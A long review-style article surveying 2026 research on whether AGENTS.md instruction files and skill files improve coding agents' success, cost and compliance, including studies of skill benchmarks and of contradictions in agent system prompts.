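Most generated instruction files contain an overview of the project's structure, but Gloaguen and colleagues found that it didn't meaningfully help any agent find the right code faster. They counted the steps an agent took before it first touched a file that the real fix had changed. GPT-5.1 mini took longer with an instruction file than without one, because it searched for the file and read it, sometimes several times, although the harness had already put the text in its prompt.

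The likely reason is that the overview repeats what the agent can easily find elsewhere. To check, the researchers generated the files as usual, then deleted all the project's other documentation before the agent started work. They left out Claude Code to save money. Generated files then raised the pass rate by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' own files. This may explain why some developers report a clear improvement after adding a file, since many small projects have hardly any documentation. Their teams might get the same benefit from a README, which human colleagues could also use.

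Gloaguen and colleagues also removed one topic at a time from the generated files and reran GPT-5.2. Removing the instructions on testing cut the cost per task by 21% on CtxBench and 16% on SWE-bench Lite. The pass rate fell by 1.5 points on one benchmark and rose by 3.4 on the other, but neither change was significant. Having a stronger model write the file for a weaker one didn't reliably help.

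### Studies that found faster runs, or no difference

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and Mohsenimofidi, 2026) reports results that seem to contradict the higher costs. Agents worked on 124 pull requests from ten projects, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median running time was 28.6% lower and the agents produced 16.6% fewer output tokens. Task completion was comparable, though Polandra and colleagues point out that the study didn't evaluate whether the code was correct.

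The studies may disagree partly because they used different measures. Lulla and colleagues reported median running time, while the ETH team reported average cost, and a file can shorten the typical run while making a few runs much longer. But this can't fully explain the disagreement, because fewer output tokens in one study are hard to reconcile with more reasoning in the other.

Khatri (2026), an independent researcher, tried to reconcile the two in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* The study ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on tasks from three Python projects, three times each, in 288 scored runs. The agents worked with no instruction file, with the whole file in the prompt, or with a hint to consult a set of topic pages when needed. Claude Code succeeded in 24 of 45 attempts with no file, 25 with the whole file and 25 with the hint. Codex succeeded in 30, 29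 and 27 of 51 attempts under the same conditions.

The experiment had only 15 tasks for Claude Code and 17 for Codex, so it could miss large effects. Khatri estimated by simulation that it would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and that a reliable test for a 10-point effect would need 120 to 200 tasks. The study's close look at failures is more useful. In four tasks, the agent's code failed only a few of the hidden tests, so one more piece of information might have been enough, but Khatri found no missing fact in any of them. For example, one task required renewing a login token before it expired, and the agent instead wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri then reran two of the four tasks 36 times in total, and the project's instruction file never turned a failing task into a passing one.

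Khatri suggests that the earlier studies disagreed because one used Codex agents and the other used Claude agents, and a task that is borderline for one agent may be trivial or hopeless for another. The point about borderline tasks is sound, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement, because three of the four agents in the ETH test were not Claude and the cost rose with all four.

A better explanation, based on Khatri's data, is that a file's effect may depend on which instructions it contains. The instruction file for opshin, a compiler, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file, 2.4 times with the whole file in the prompt, and 1.7 times with the topic pages. The average attempt fell from 45 minutes to 34 in both cases. Codex showed no such change, and Khatri noticed the effect only after the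 experiment, on a handful of tasks. Still, the effect is plausible. A warning about slow tests saves time, while a general instruction to test leads to more test runs, and the ETH team found that removing the testing instructions made agents cheaper. If so, two samples of projects could easily give opposite averages, and a team would learn more from reading its own file than from either average.

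Polandra and colleagues studied the contents of instruction files more systematically, though in a rather artificial setting. They defined five categories of instruction, such as a project overview, descriptions of functions and steps for rebuilding the project, and had agents write files with all 31 possible combinations for five very small Python libraries. An agent then had to rebuild each library from scratch using only the file. Gemma 4, a small open model, never produced a library that passed all the original tests. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 13% of cases, and its best results came from files with one to three categories.

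Files with steps for rebuilding did best with GPT-5.4, with 13 full passes in 80 attempts. Files with implementation details had the fewest full passes. The reported percentages imply 5 in 80 attempts with those details and about 15 in 75 without them. The gap is surprisingly large, but each combination ran only once, and the agents sometimes put material from one category into another. In everyday work, the agent can also read the existing code. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that a fuller file is better, but it does not reliably show which category to drop.

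A few results are more favourable. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites one evaluation in which rules files improved task success and another in which they made no measurable difference. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites a study in which the only rules that improved performance on their own were explicit prohibitions. In the same study, rules picked at random did about as well as rules that people had selected, which suggests that some of the benefit had little to do with what the rules said.

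### Do agents obey the file?

Records from the ETH experiment suggest that agents act on instruction files, so ignoring them probably doesn't explain a lack of benefit. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't. Some of that gap is due to differences between projects, since a file usually mentions uv because the project uses it. But agents also used such tools more often when the researchers added the file to the same project.

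Results from real projects are more mixed. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) collected 621 versions of instruction files from GitHub, along with 6,541 commits, or saved changes, that Copilot, Claude Code or Codex had made while such files were in force. A small language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions, but only 6,552 were explicit, practicable and checkable from the changed code. A second model then wrote scripts to check these, and the scripts for 4,123 instructions passed automatic tests. For about half of those instructions, no agent had changed a relevant file, which left 2,053.

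On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but the median was 100%. Agents always followed 1,116 of the instructions, never followed 766, and sometimes followed the other 171.

This suggests that agents treat each instruction as either binding or irrelevant, and Voria and colleagues compare compliance to a switch rather than a dial. Small samples explain some of the split, but not all of it. The median instruction had only three relevant commits, and 540 instructions had just one, which can only give 0% or 100%. But if agents had an independent 60% chance of complying each time, only about 9% of instructions with five commits would be always or never followed (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵). Among instructions with at least five commits, the actual share was 86%.

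Something must therefore stay the same from one commit to the next. It could be how the agent treats the rule, but it could also be a faulty checking script, which gives the same wrong answer every time. The researchers inspected 94 of the accepted scripts and found that 27 didn't check what the instruction required. The most common fault was treating an example in the instruction file, such as a particular file name, as a requirement, which nearly every commit would fail. Scripts could also overstate compliance, because 62% of the accepted ones report compliance when they find nothing relevant to check. The researchers filtered out irrelevant commits to limit this, but they filtered by file type, so some got through. The scripts also checked whole files rather than only the lines the agent had changed, so an old violation could count against the agent repeatedly.

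Nobody knows what the agents would have done without the file, either. An instruction to name methods in the language's usual style will show close to 100% compliance even if the agent ignores it. For all these reasons, 60% is not a good estimate of how often agents obey. The comparisons between groups are slightly more reliable. Agents followed instructions about implementation more often than those about testing (63.6% against 49.2%), and this difference persisted when Voria and colleagues left out instructions with few commits. Copilot also had a higher compliance rate than Claude Code (66% against 52%), but the two were given different files.

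The method can't cover an instruction like "run the linter", which leaves no trace in the code, and the ETH results suggest that agents follow this sort of instruction well. The two studies are therefore compatible, because an agent may reliably use the tool a file names and still miss a convention about how to organise tests.

Whether the harness loads the text automatically matters a great deal. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a study in which agents without a reminder opened a separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. Turning rules into software checks also helps. The same paper describes ContextCov, which compiles the rules in AGENTS.md into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with ContextCov, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt.

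### How an obeyed instruction can make the work worse

If agents mostly follow the file, a badly chosen instruction is a bigger problem than an ignored one. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), by Weinberger and Hozez of the company PointFive, measured the effects of individual sentences in a prompt. They registered their hypotheses and measures before seeing any results, and retested the main findings on eight tasks they had set aside. The study covers 24 small programming tasks, six large open models plus Claude Sonnet 5, and two harnesses, Claude Code and Pi. Each task started with a plain prompt that had a clear goal and a test command, and the researchers added one request at a time.

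| Added request | Reasoning tokens compared with the plain prompt | Change in the work |
|---|---|---|
| Develop and compare several approaches | 2.4 to 7.4 times | About three approaches worked out and then discarded |
| Think very deeply | 1.6 to 2.2 times | No more hypotheses or checks than before |
| Be absolutely certain | 1.3 to 1.9 times | More checks after the tests had passed |
| The same requirements restated | About the same | None |
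| Make the smallest change and stop early | 0.5 to 1.2 times | None on clearly specified tasks |

The range in each row covers the open models on which the researchers confirmed or tested that request. The harm came from sentences that gave the model more work, not from the prompt's length, since repeating the requirements made the prompt much longer but did almost no harm.

The request for several approaches began "Develop several distinct approaches to this fix, compare their trade-offs explicitly". Agents succeeded in 95.2% of runs with this request and 96.5% without it. On the easiest tasks, the request lowered the success rate from 98.8% to 96.4%, and agents more often changed code outside the task. There was weak evidence of a benefit on harder tasks, but it disappeared when the researchers used separate runs to decide which tasks were hard. They also read the records and found no case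 where a discarded approach had turned up a solution that an agent without the request had looked for and missed.

The demand for certainty was an instruction not to consider the task complete "until you are certain beyond any doubt". No test can provide that certainty, so the model had no clear point at which to stop. After the tests had passed, the open models typically made one or two extra tool calls, and in the worst case one reran a passing test suite six times. With Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, the same instruction multiplied output tokens by about four, although the estimate is rough (1.4 to 8.6 times). Runs in Pi used far fewer tokens to begin with. A rule that adds few tokens in one harness may therefore add many in another.

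The runs that repeated their checks most cost about 18 times as much as clean runs. That difference shouldn't all be attributed to the sentence, because harness problems or a difficult task can also make an agent repeat itself, and the figure doesn't separate these causes.

Instructions to do less can also cause failures. The efficiency prompt included instructions to "inspect additional files only when evidence requires it" and to "stop as soon as the acceptance criteria pass". On clearly specified tasks, this did no measurable harm and halved the reasoning of one model, GLM-5.2. But on a task with an ambiguous description, Sonnet 5 failed the hidden tests in three of five runs, compared with none of five without the instruction. The missing requirements were in a project file that the agent didn't open, because the visible tests had passed and its instructions were to stop there. The difference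 could be due to chance (p is about 0.17), but the unopened file makes the cause fairly clear.

Wrong information also makes more work for models. When the prompt suggested a false location for the bug, they used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens, at the median. An outdated line in an instruction file could have the same effect on any task it relates to.

These findings may not carry over to instruction files, for two main reasons. First, Weinberger and Hozez put the sentences in the user's request, not in a file. The difference may be small in Codex, which gives instruction files the same rank as the user's messages, but nobody has tested it here. Second, a sentence in a file would apply to every task, including those where it makes no sense.

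The other reason is that the tasks were small and almost always solvable, so careful thought had little chance to help. Few of them required a choice between different designs, where comparing approaches ought to help most. In a separate experiment on 25 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the researchers raised the model's effort setting, which controls how much it reasons, instead of changing the wording. The extra work sometimes helped. Sonnet 5 solved 12 tasks at low effort, 19 at high and 17 at the highest setting. Opus 5, a stronger model, solved 17, 18 and 16, while its cost per solved task rose from $0.75 to $3.62. Extra thinking can be worth the cost, but a permanent sentence in a file is a poor way to get it, because it applies to the easy tasks too.

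### What belongs in the file

Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files for now and limiting handwritten ones to what the agent needs and can't find in the README. The best candidates are commands and conventions that the code doesn't show. For example, an agent can see that a project has tests, but it may not find out that the full suite takes 20 minutes until after starting it. It also can't infer that a team wants uv instead of the more common pip.

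A pass rate doesn't measure most of the benefit of such lines. Hidden tests pass whether or not the agent used the right package manager, followed the house style or updated the documentation. But a human reviewer may reject a working change that gets any of these wrong, and then somebody has to redo it. If a file prevents that, it may well be worth a 20% higher bill. None of these experiments measured reviewers' time, so the argument for this benefit relies on common sense and the finding that agents use the tools a file names.

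The tests also leave out some of the situations where a file should help most. The ETH team and Khatri used only Python projects, and models have seen a lot of Python in training. Results might differ for an unusual language with its own build tools. Khatri also notes that no file in that experiment centered on a fact the agent provably couldn't infer. All three were ordinary guides like those teams already have.

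The wording of the rules matters too. Voria and colleagues advise one concrete action per rule, without phrases like "when appropriate", and prefer rules that someone can check in the changed code. Weinberger and Hozez suggest replacing demands for certainty with a rule that has a stopping point, such as running the relevant tests after the last edit and repeating them only after a further change or a failure. They also suggest that any rule about stopping early should require the agent to look through the project first if the task is unclear.

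## Do skill files help or hurt?

The harness normally loads a skill's full text only when it is needed, so skills seem to add guidance using less context than instruction files. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills in public collections. Three benchmarks have measured how skills affect an agent's results. One found a large gain, one found almost no effect, and one found a small loss.

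### Three benchmarks, three results

SkillsBench has 87 tasks from eight fields, 16 of them in software engineering. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, three times without skills and three times with curated skills, which contributors supplied and reviewers checked. The curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points, Codex with GPT-5.5 gained 19.7 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 24.8. When the agents in these three configurations wrote their own skills, they scored 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points lower than with no skills.

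Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied only programming in *SWE-Skills-Bench*. They matched each of 98 public skills with a real project and had a model write ten tasks per skill. Four combinations of model and harness each attempted every task once with the skill and once without. The average pass ratio, the share of a task's checks that the agent's work passes, was 76.6% without skills and 76.9% with them.

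Han and colleagues found no significant effect for 92 of the 98 skills. Four skills helped and two hurt, but with 98 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance could produce about five such results. Two of the six are more convincing because their effects were at least 10 points in the same direction in all four combinations. A skill for Viper, a library that manages a program's settings, raised the pass ratio from 59.6% to 77.3%. The skill asyncio-patterns, which covers Python's tools for running several operations at once, lowered the ratio from 83.2% to 66.2%.

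*Signal or Noise?* (Yang and Ding, 2026) presents the third benchmark, WebDev-Skills-Bench, built from 31 public web development skills and 50 small web projects. Adding a matching skill lowered the average pass rate of all four models tested. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.2 points, Qwen3-Coder-30B 2.3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 2.0 and GPT-5.1 1.3, although the loss for GPT-5.1 could be due to chance. Token use rose by 72% to 91% for three of the models. It rose by 394% for DeepSeek, partly because DeepSeek's runs without a skill often failed early and so used few tokens.

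Some papers still cite older figures from these benchmarks. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes an earlier SkillsBench result in which curated skills raised scores by 16.2 points and self-written ones lowered them by only 1.3. The gain has barely changed since then, but the loss is now several times larger. Yang and Ding cite an earlier SWE-Skills-Bench finding that 39 of its original 49 skills didn't raise the pass rate.

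### Separating a skill's length from its content

A skill could do harm because its advice is bad or because it makes the prompt longer. WebDev-Skills-Bench is the only one of the three benchmarks designed to distinguish these two causes.

Each of its projects consists of 20 tasks in a fixed order, and later tasks build on earlier ones. The model gets two attempts at each task, and if both fail, the project ends there. The pass rate is the share of tasks solved within two attempts. Yang and Ding judged all 1,550 pairings of a skill with a project and found 117 in which the skill matched the project's main technology. They then compared four conditions, with three runs of each:

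- no skill;
- the matching skill;
- an irrelevant skill whose length is within 5% of the matching one's;
- the matching skill with one part removed, for five selected pairs.

The irrelevant skill is the length-matched control. If N, M and I are the pass rates with no skill, the matching skill and the irrelevant skill, then

M − N = (I − N) + (M − I)

The left side is the skill's total effect. The first term on the right is the effect of adding a skill of that length, and the second is the effect of the matching skill's content. In percentage points, the results were:

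| Model | Total | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

An irrelevant skill hurt Sonnet 4 nearly four fifths as much as the real one. A shorter skill should therefore do less harm, but it probably wouldn't help either, because the estimated effect of the content is slightly negative and not distinguishable from zero. For this model, the best remedy is usually to leave the skill out. Qwen gained 1.2 points from the content and lost 3.5 from the added length, so a much shorter skill with the same advice might be better than no skill. The added length barely hurt GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, so cutting text at random wouldn't help them much, and somebody would have to find and fix the bad advice.

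Some independent evidence supports shortening skills. *Skill Roulette* (2026) cites a test of 600 skills in which compressed versions scored 2.8% higher than the originals. The compressed versions kept reference material in files that the agent could open when needed.

The split is less certain than it looks in the table. Sonnet 4's overall pass rate without a skill varied by 4.4 points across the three repeats, and the content terms for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek are only a little over one point. The control also changes more than length, because an irrelevant skill is full of instructions for some other framework, and these could mislead the model. Liu and Han found that nearly 16,000 extra tokens of standing text in Claude Code made no measurable difference, whereas the longest skill here is about 22,000 characters, or roughly 5,500 tokens. The two studies used different models, but this result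 makes length alone a less plausible explanation. A control made of neutral filler text would separate the effect of length from that of irrelevant instructions.

### Why the losses fall on easy tasks

Yang and Ding found that skills caused consistent losses only on easy tasks, where the pass rate fell by 4.0 points for GPT-5.1, 5.3 for Sonnet 4, 7.3 for DeepSeek and 10.7 for Qwen. Results on moderate and challenging tasks were too noisy to show a pattern, though DeepSeek gained 11.7 points on the moderate ones.

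This is partly arithmetic, because a skill can only break a task the model would otherwise have solved. Yang and Ding also propose a mechanism they call retry lock-in. On easy tasks, a model often fixes a small mistake from its first attempt by trying something different. A skill that prescribes how to do things leaves the model less freedom to vary its second attempt.

In one example, Sonnet 4 worked on the same project with and without a skill called react-expert. The fourth task was to add a pop-up form titled "Create Blog". In both runs, the model's first attempt put the words "Create Blog" on the form's heading and its submit button. The test searches for a single element containing those words, so it failed when it found two. On the second attempt without the skill, the model renamed the button "Submit", passed, and continued to the eleventh task. With the skill, it renamed the button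 "Create Blog Post", following the skill's advice to use button labels that restate the action. The new label still contained "Create Blog", so the test failed again and the project ended.

The skill's advice about labels is reasonable, and a human user might prefer the second button. The failure came from combining that advice with an overly strict test and a benchmark that stops after two failures, whereas an agent in ordinary use can usually try a third time. The trace covers one of three runs, and that run alone lowered the project's average from 55% to 40%. The trace shows that retry lock-in can happen, but nobody has counted how often it does.

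Skills can also help a model pass an early task it would otherwise fail. In another project, Sonnet 4 kept creating empty page elements, which have no size and so failed a visibility test. It solved none of the project's tasks without a skill or with an irrelevant one. The matching skill recommended giving elements both text and an explicit visibility setting, and the pass rate rose to 18%.

To see which parts of a skill are useful, Yang and Ding removed one part at a time in five pairs where the skill had helped. On average, prohibitions raised the pass rate by 3.1 points, positive rules had no effect, and example code lowered it by 0.7. Prohibitions look most promising, but the interval for their effect runs from −3.3 to 9.8. A separate test gives p = 0.008, but it treats tasks within a project as independent when each depends on the ones before it. Although the average effect of example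 code was small, it differed widely between models, with examples raising DeepSeek's pass rate by 8.3 points and lowering Sonnet 4's by 15.3.

### Why results on one model hardly predict another

The same skill in the same project often had opposite effects on different models. On one project, the database-optimizer skill raised Sonnet 4's score from 33% to 67% but lowered DeepSeek's from 42% to 20% and Qwen's from 22% to zero. Across all 117 skill-project pairs, the correlation between any two models' gains and losses was between −0.08 and 0.12. Yang and Ding conclude that it is unsafe to test a skill on a strong model and then use it with a cheaper one.

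That advice is sound, but noise probably explains much of the missing correlation. If each measurement is mostly chance, two sets of measurements will disagree even when the true effects are the same. Only 1% of pairs gained on all four models and 4% lost on all four. If the outcomes were independent, we would expect about 0.6% and 6%, given each model's rates of gains and losses. These figures are consistent with both noise and real differences between the models. Comparing repeated runs of a single model, pair by pair, would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

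Han and colleagues found similarly low correlations, from −0.11 to 0.21, but ran each condition only once. Even with the same model, Kimi-K2.6, 40 of the 98 skills helped in one harness and hurt in the other, though most of those effects were small enough that chance could have reversed them.

However, in one of their cases, a skill for the testing tool Vitest raised the pass ratio of GPT-5.4-mini in Codex by 41 points. The projects came without their dependencies installed. Without the skill, this agent installed them in only four of ten tasks and submitted untested code in the rest. With the skill, it installed them and ran the tests every time. The other three combinations of model and harness already did so in nine or ten of the ten tasks, and the skill had no reliable effect on them. A skill's benefit therefore depends on what the agent would do without it, which varies with the model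 and harness, and this skill would be redundant for a better model that installs dependencies by default.

### What goes wrong inside a harmful skill

The cause of the damage from asyncio-patterns is unknown. Han and colleagues attribute it to broad guidance that fits the tasks poorly, but they don't publish a record of a run in which this happened. The loss was between 16 and 19 points in all four combinations and affected eight of the ten tasks. A loss this uniform suggests that the cause is the skill itself, or how the tests treat code that follows it, rather than a weakness of one agent.

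They did trace the failure of another skill, github-actions-templates, which contains templates for automated build and test jobs. In one task, the agent had to create four such files in a folder named `ci/`. The skill includes a very similar template whose first line gives the file's location as `.github/workflows/`, the usual folder for these jobs. Without the skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code put the files in the right folder and passed all 16 checks. With it, the agent copied the template's location and failed 14. The same thing happened on two other tasks.

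Missing or misplaced output seems fairly common among the worst failures. Of the 118 cases in which a skill lowered a task's score by at least 50 points, 39 had this problem, while none of the matching runs without the skill did. A template with a fixed path can override an explicit request or go out of date.

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, collected failures more systematically. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenCode on tasks from SkillsBench and SWE-Skills-Bench, and looked for tasks where the agent failed with one skill but succeeded with a similar skill or with none. After discarding doubtful cases and duplicates, they had 125 failures. In 86, the agent left out or wrongly built something the task required. Another 24 involved files in the wrong place, and 13 involved a mismatch with the software environment. Most of the skills looked suitable, which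 makes them harder to weed out by reading their descriptions.

Dong and colleagues also found 182 cases where the agent succeeded but used at least twice as many tokens or twice as much time. The skill's text itself accounted for only about a quarter of these. In 114 cases the agent followed unnecessary procedures, most often excessive checking. A skill might end with an instruction to run the full test suite and fix every failure before stopping, which the agent then follows even for a tiny change. Weinberger and Hozez saw the same effect when they asked models to be certain. Dong and colleagues deliberately searched for failures, so their study doesn't show how often skills fail. Some of their single-run comparisons may also reflect ordinary variation.

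Average results can hide such failures. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) compared agents with and without skills on spreadsheet tasks and questions about financial documents. With skills, agents solved 553 tasks they had failed without them, but failed 324 they had solved, so the losses cancelled 59% of the gains. Together these changes make up 20% of all comparisons. But each condition ran only once, and in Liu and Han's data, simply rerunning hard coding tasks changed 13% of outcomes. Many of the gains and losses may therefore have nothing to do with the skills.

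Tank and Nama attribute 59 of the 81 new failures on questions about financial documents to a skill's procedure changing how the agent read its inputs, for example by leading it to the wrong table. In another 14, the agent never opened a skill, and they believe the short descriptions that installed skills add to the prompt were enough to change its behaviour.

### Skills that an agent writes for itself

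The SkillsBench result for self-written skills is weaker evidence against letting agents write them than it seems, because the experiment has several problems. One session of the agent read the task and wrote a skill without solving the task. A fresh session then attempted the task with only that skill available. The first session had no experience of doing the task, so the skill could contain only what the model already knew or guessed.

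Li and colleagues inspected selected runs and found that the Codex and Gemini agents usually ignored these skills, never opening or mentioning them in 10 of 12 records. An unused skill can't explain an 11-point loss, and missing runs could account for at most about 3 points with Gemini and 1 with Codex. Most of the loss in these two configurations therefore has no good explanation.

In Claude Code, the writing and solving sessions shared one workspace, and writing sometimes used up the whole run. In one case, the writer converted a 3D model correctly but left the result in a temporary folder because it was instructed not to solve the task. The run ended before the solver produced anything.

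Some skills did contain mistakes stated as fact. One gave the unit of a 3D scan as millimetres, and the solver used that unit and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. Yet ten days after these runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the test to accept millimetres as well.

*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that self-written skills help if the agent writes them after doing the work. On 75 SkillsBench tasks, with GPT-5.5 in every harness, each agent attempted a task, turned a usable record of that attempt into a skill, then tried the same task five more times. Scores rose from 44.8% to 47.5% in Codex, from 42.4% to 44.3% in Claude Code, and from 47.0% to 53.4% in the researchers' own harness, which also tests and repairs its skills.

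These gains came from tasks that the agents could already solve at least some of the time. The published averages imply that, without skills, the agents scored almost nothing on the tasks for which they failed to write a skill. The agents also repeated the same tasks, so a skill could record the answer as well as the method. The result is therefore a poor guide to new problems, but it is relevant to a team that repeats nearly the same chore every week, such as preparing a release. On a second benchmark, self-written skills added only 1 to 5 points, compared with about 29 for skills written by people.

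Existing source code may be a better source of skills than an agent's own attempts. In *Grounded Skill Synthesis from Code at Scale for Agentic Intelligence*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models extract about a million procedures from popular GitHub projects. To check each procedure, one model tried to rebuild the original code from it alone, and another compared the result with the source. Retrieving these skills improved scores in 57 of 72 comparisons, including all nine on SWE-bench Verified. The skills helped most when the model used them to plan its work or to criticise a solution it had already written. These uses may constrain the model less than having to follow a procedure throughout.

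### Why the benchmarks disagree

The three benchmarks chose their tasks and skills in very different ways:

| | SkillsBench | SWE-Skills-Bench | WebDev-Skills-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Specialist work in eight fields | Programming tasks that a model wrote from each skill | An existing set of web projects |
| Skills | Top quarter by a quality score | Public skills from a marketplace's rankings | Public skills from well-known collections |
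| How the agent gets the skill | Finds and opens it when needed | A command loads it at the start | It is part of every prompt |
| Average effect | +16.6 points | +0.3 points | −1.3 to −4.2 points |

The choice of tasks probably matters most. Li and colleagues accepted a task only if it was much easier with skills, and reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. This is a reasonable way to study how good skills work, but it guarantees a large average gain. Han and colleagues' instructions for writing tasks, by contrast, required that an agent be able to finish each one "without hidden knowledge". A detailed task description leaves less for a skill to add, so their near-zero average may understate how much skills help when a request is vague.

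Skills seem to help most when they supply knowledge the model lacks. In one SkillsBench task, agents had to estimate flood risk from river measurements. They succeeded in 1.9% of attempts without a skill and 68.5% with one that named the standard statistical method and explained how to apply it. Gains from skills averaged 28.8 points in the natural sciences but 11.6 in software engineering, the second-lowest of the eight fields. Models have seen plenty of React and Python code in training, so a general guide to either is likely to repeat what they already know. Gloaguen and colleagues similarly found that an overview of the code in an instruction file added little unless the project had no other documentation.

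The skills in SkillsBench were also better made than public skills in general, averaging 10.1 on a 12-point quality scale compared with 6.2. Its results therefore show how much a well-made skill can help with a task that needs it, while the other two benchmarks are closer to what happens when a programmer installs a popular skill for a familiar framework.

How skills reach the agent may explain some of the rest. WebDev-Skills-Bench puts the skill in every prompt, even for the easy tasks where it hurt performance the most. An agent that decides when to open a skill can avoid this, but it may not open one it needs.

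SkillsBench contains very little evidence of harm. Curated skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of its 87 tasks, but the largest drop, 7.4 points, amounts to four fewer successes in 54 attempts. Tasks with short and medium-length skills gained 19.0 and 21.5 points respectively, while the five tasks with the longest documentation gained 0.7. Length may not be the cause, because each group contains different tasks.

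### Results with newer models

WebDev-Skills-Bench tested older models, such as Sonnet 4, which dates from May 2025. SkillsBench includes later ones, and they still benefit from curated skills. In the OpenHands harness, GPT-5.5 gained 15.8 points, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 11.1, and its successor, Opus 4.8, gained 8.4. The smaller gain for Opus 4.8 is consistent with newer models needing less guidance, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

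*Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reports on skills drawn from individual developers' past sessions, including some written by GPT-6 Astra. Agents with any kind of skill took more turns, used more tools, changed more code and checked their work more systematically than agents without one. A generic skill led to the highest task-completion score and used the most tokens. With personalized skills, developers' follow-up messages about unmet requirements rose from an average of 0.29 to 0.37. None of these newer tests includes an irrelevant skill of equal length, so they can't show whether the added text alone still hurts the models' performance.

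## What happens when instructions conflict or go out of date?

Different people write an agent's system prompt, instruction files and skills at different times, so some instructions contradict each other, and others stop matching the code they describe. When instructions conflict, a model usually picks one and carries on, whereas an ordinary program would often stop with an error. The developer may therefore never learn about the conflict.

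### Contradictions inside one system prompt

Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, looked for contradictions in the system prompts of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The most detailed analysis covers the 1,490-line prompt of a Claude Code release from February 2026. Mason split it into 56 blocks and labelled each by topic and by whether it orders, forbids, advises or informs. Comparing every block with every other for five kinds of fault would take about 15,680 checks (56 × 56 × 5), so Mason filtered out unrelated pairs, which left 100 to 200.

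This turned up 21 "interference patterns", places where two instructions contradict, duplicate or obstruct each other. Mason rated four critical, three major and 14 minor.

All four critical patterns involve TodoWrite, a tool the agent uses to keep a to-do list. The general instructions told the model to "ALWAYS use" it, while the instructions for making a commit and for opening a pull request said "NEVER use TodoWrite". An agent asked to make a commit therefore has to break one of these rules. The count of four overstates the problem, because Mason separately counted each pairing of the two passages that recommend the tool with the two that forbid it. A human reader would probably treat the ban as an exception to the general rule, and the model may well do the same. If it doesn't, it will probably make an unnecessary to-do list.

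Rules can also conflict in plan mode, in which the agent works out an approach before changing anything. The prompt restricts the file-editing tools in this mode, and a separate general rule forbids using the command line for file operations. Neither rule refers to the other, and together they can leave the agent with no permitted way to write a file. This may do little harm, since plan mode exists to prevent edits, but an agent with good reason to write a file, such as to save its notes, would have to break a rule or give up.

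Most of the other patterns are duplicates. The rule that the agent must read a file before editing it appears in the general instructions and again in the definitions of two tools, with slightly different wording each time. The copies agree for now, but somebody who changes one may forget the others. Shorter prompts can have contradictions too. Gemini CLI's prompt, which has only 245 lines, requires a one-sentence explanation before every tool call but limits output to fewer than three lines. An agent can't follow both rules on a task with many calls.

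Mason analysed the text of the prompts, not the agents' behaviour, so the work identifies possible faults but doesn't show how often these contradictions cause mistakes. In October 2026, Mason corrected several statements about a second part of the work, in which language models read the three prompts in turn and noted anything interesting, producing 152 findings. Mason had originally claimed that a person had reviewed all the findings and that different models had confirmed them. But Mason had recorded no verdicts on individual findings, and the models were told not to repeat earlier findings, so they couldn't confirm them. For the same reason, the claim that different models notice different kinds of fault is now only a hypothesis. Mason also admitted to ending the searches of the Codex and Gemini prompts as soon as one model advised stopping, instead of waiting for three in a row.

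These corrections don't affect the 21 patterns, but the patterns rely on one person's labels. A later Claude Code release reorganised the prompt and moved much of the tool text out of it, so some of the contradictions may be gone.

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open models on 1,080 short scenarios with contradictory instructions, such as different naming styles for the same field. Software scored the nearly 1.9 million replies. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either, depending on the model. When the lines were in separate messages, they followed the first in only 23% to 63%. A keyword search found that at most 2.9% of the replies mentioned the conflict or hedged.

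This could matter a great deal for the ratchet habit, because developers often add a correction at the end of an instruction file. The harness sends the whole file in one message, so the model might follow an older rule further up instead of the correction. Replacing the old line would be safer than adding a new one below it. However, the experiment used Qwen and gpt-oss models and mostly very short prompts, and nobody has shown that the strongest coding agents behave the same way.

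### Contradictions in project files

dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, examined 100 instruction files from popular open-source projects. Programmers use "smell" for a sign of possible trouble in code, and the researchers drew up a list of six such signs from 14 web articles. They detected two of them by simple thresholds and used a small Gemini model to find the other four. One researcher then checked the model's findings by hand.

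| Smell | Meaning | Files flagged | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | Repeats rules that a linter or formatter can enforce | 62 | 58 |
| Context bloat | Has 200 lines or more | 42 | Not applicable |
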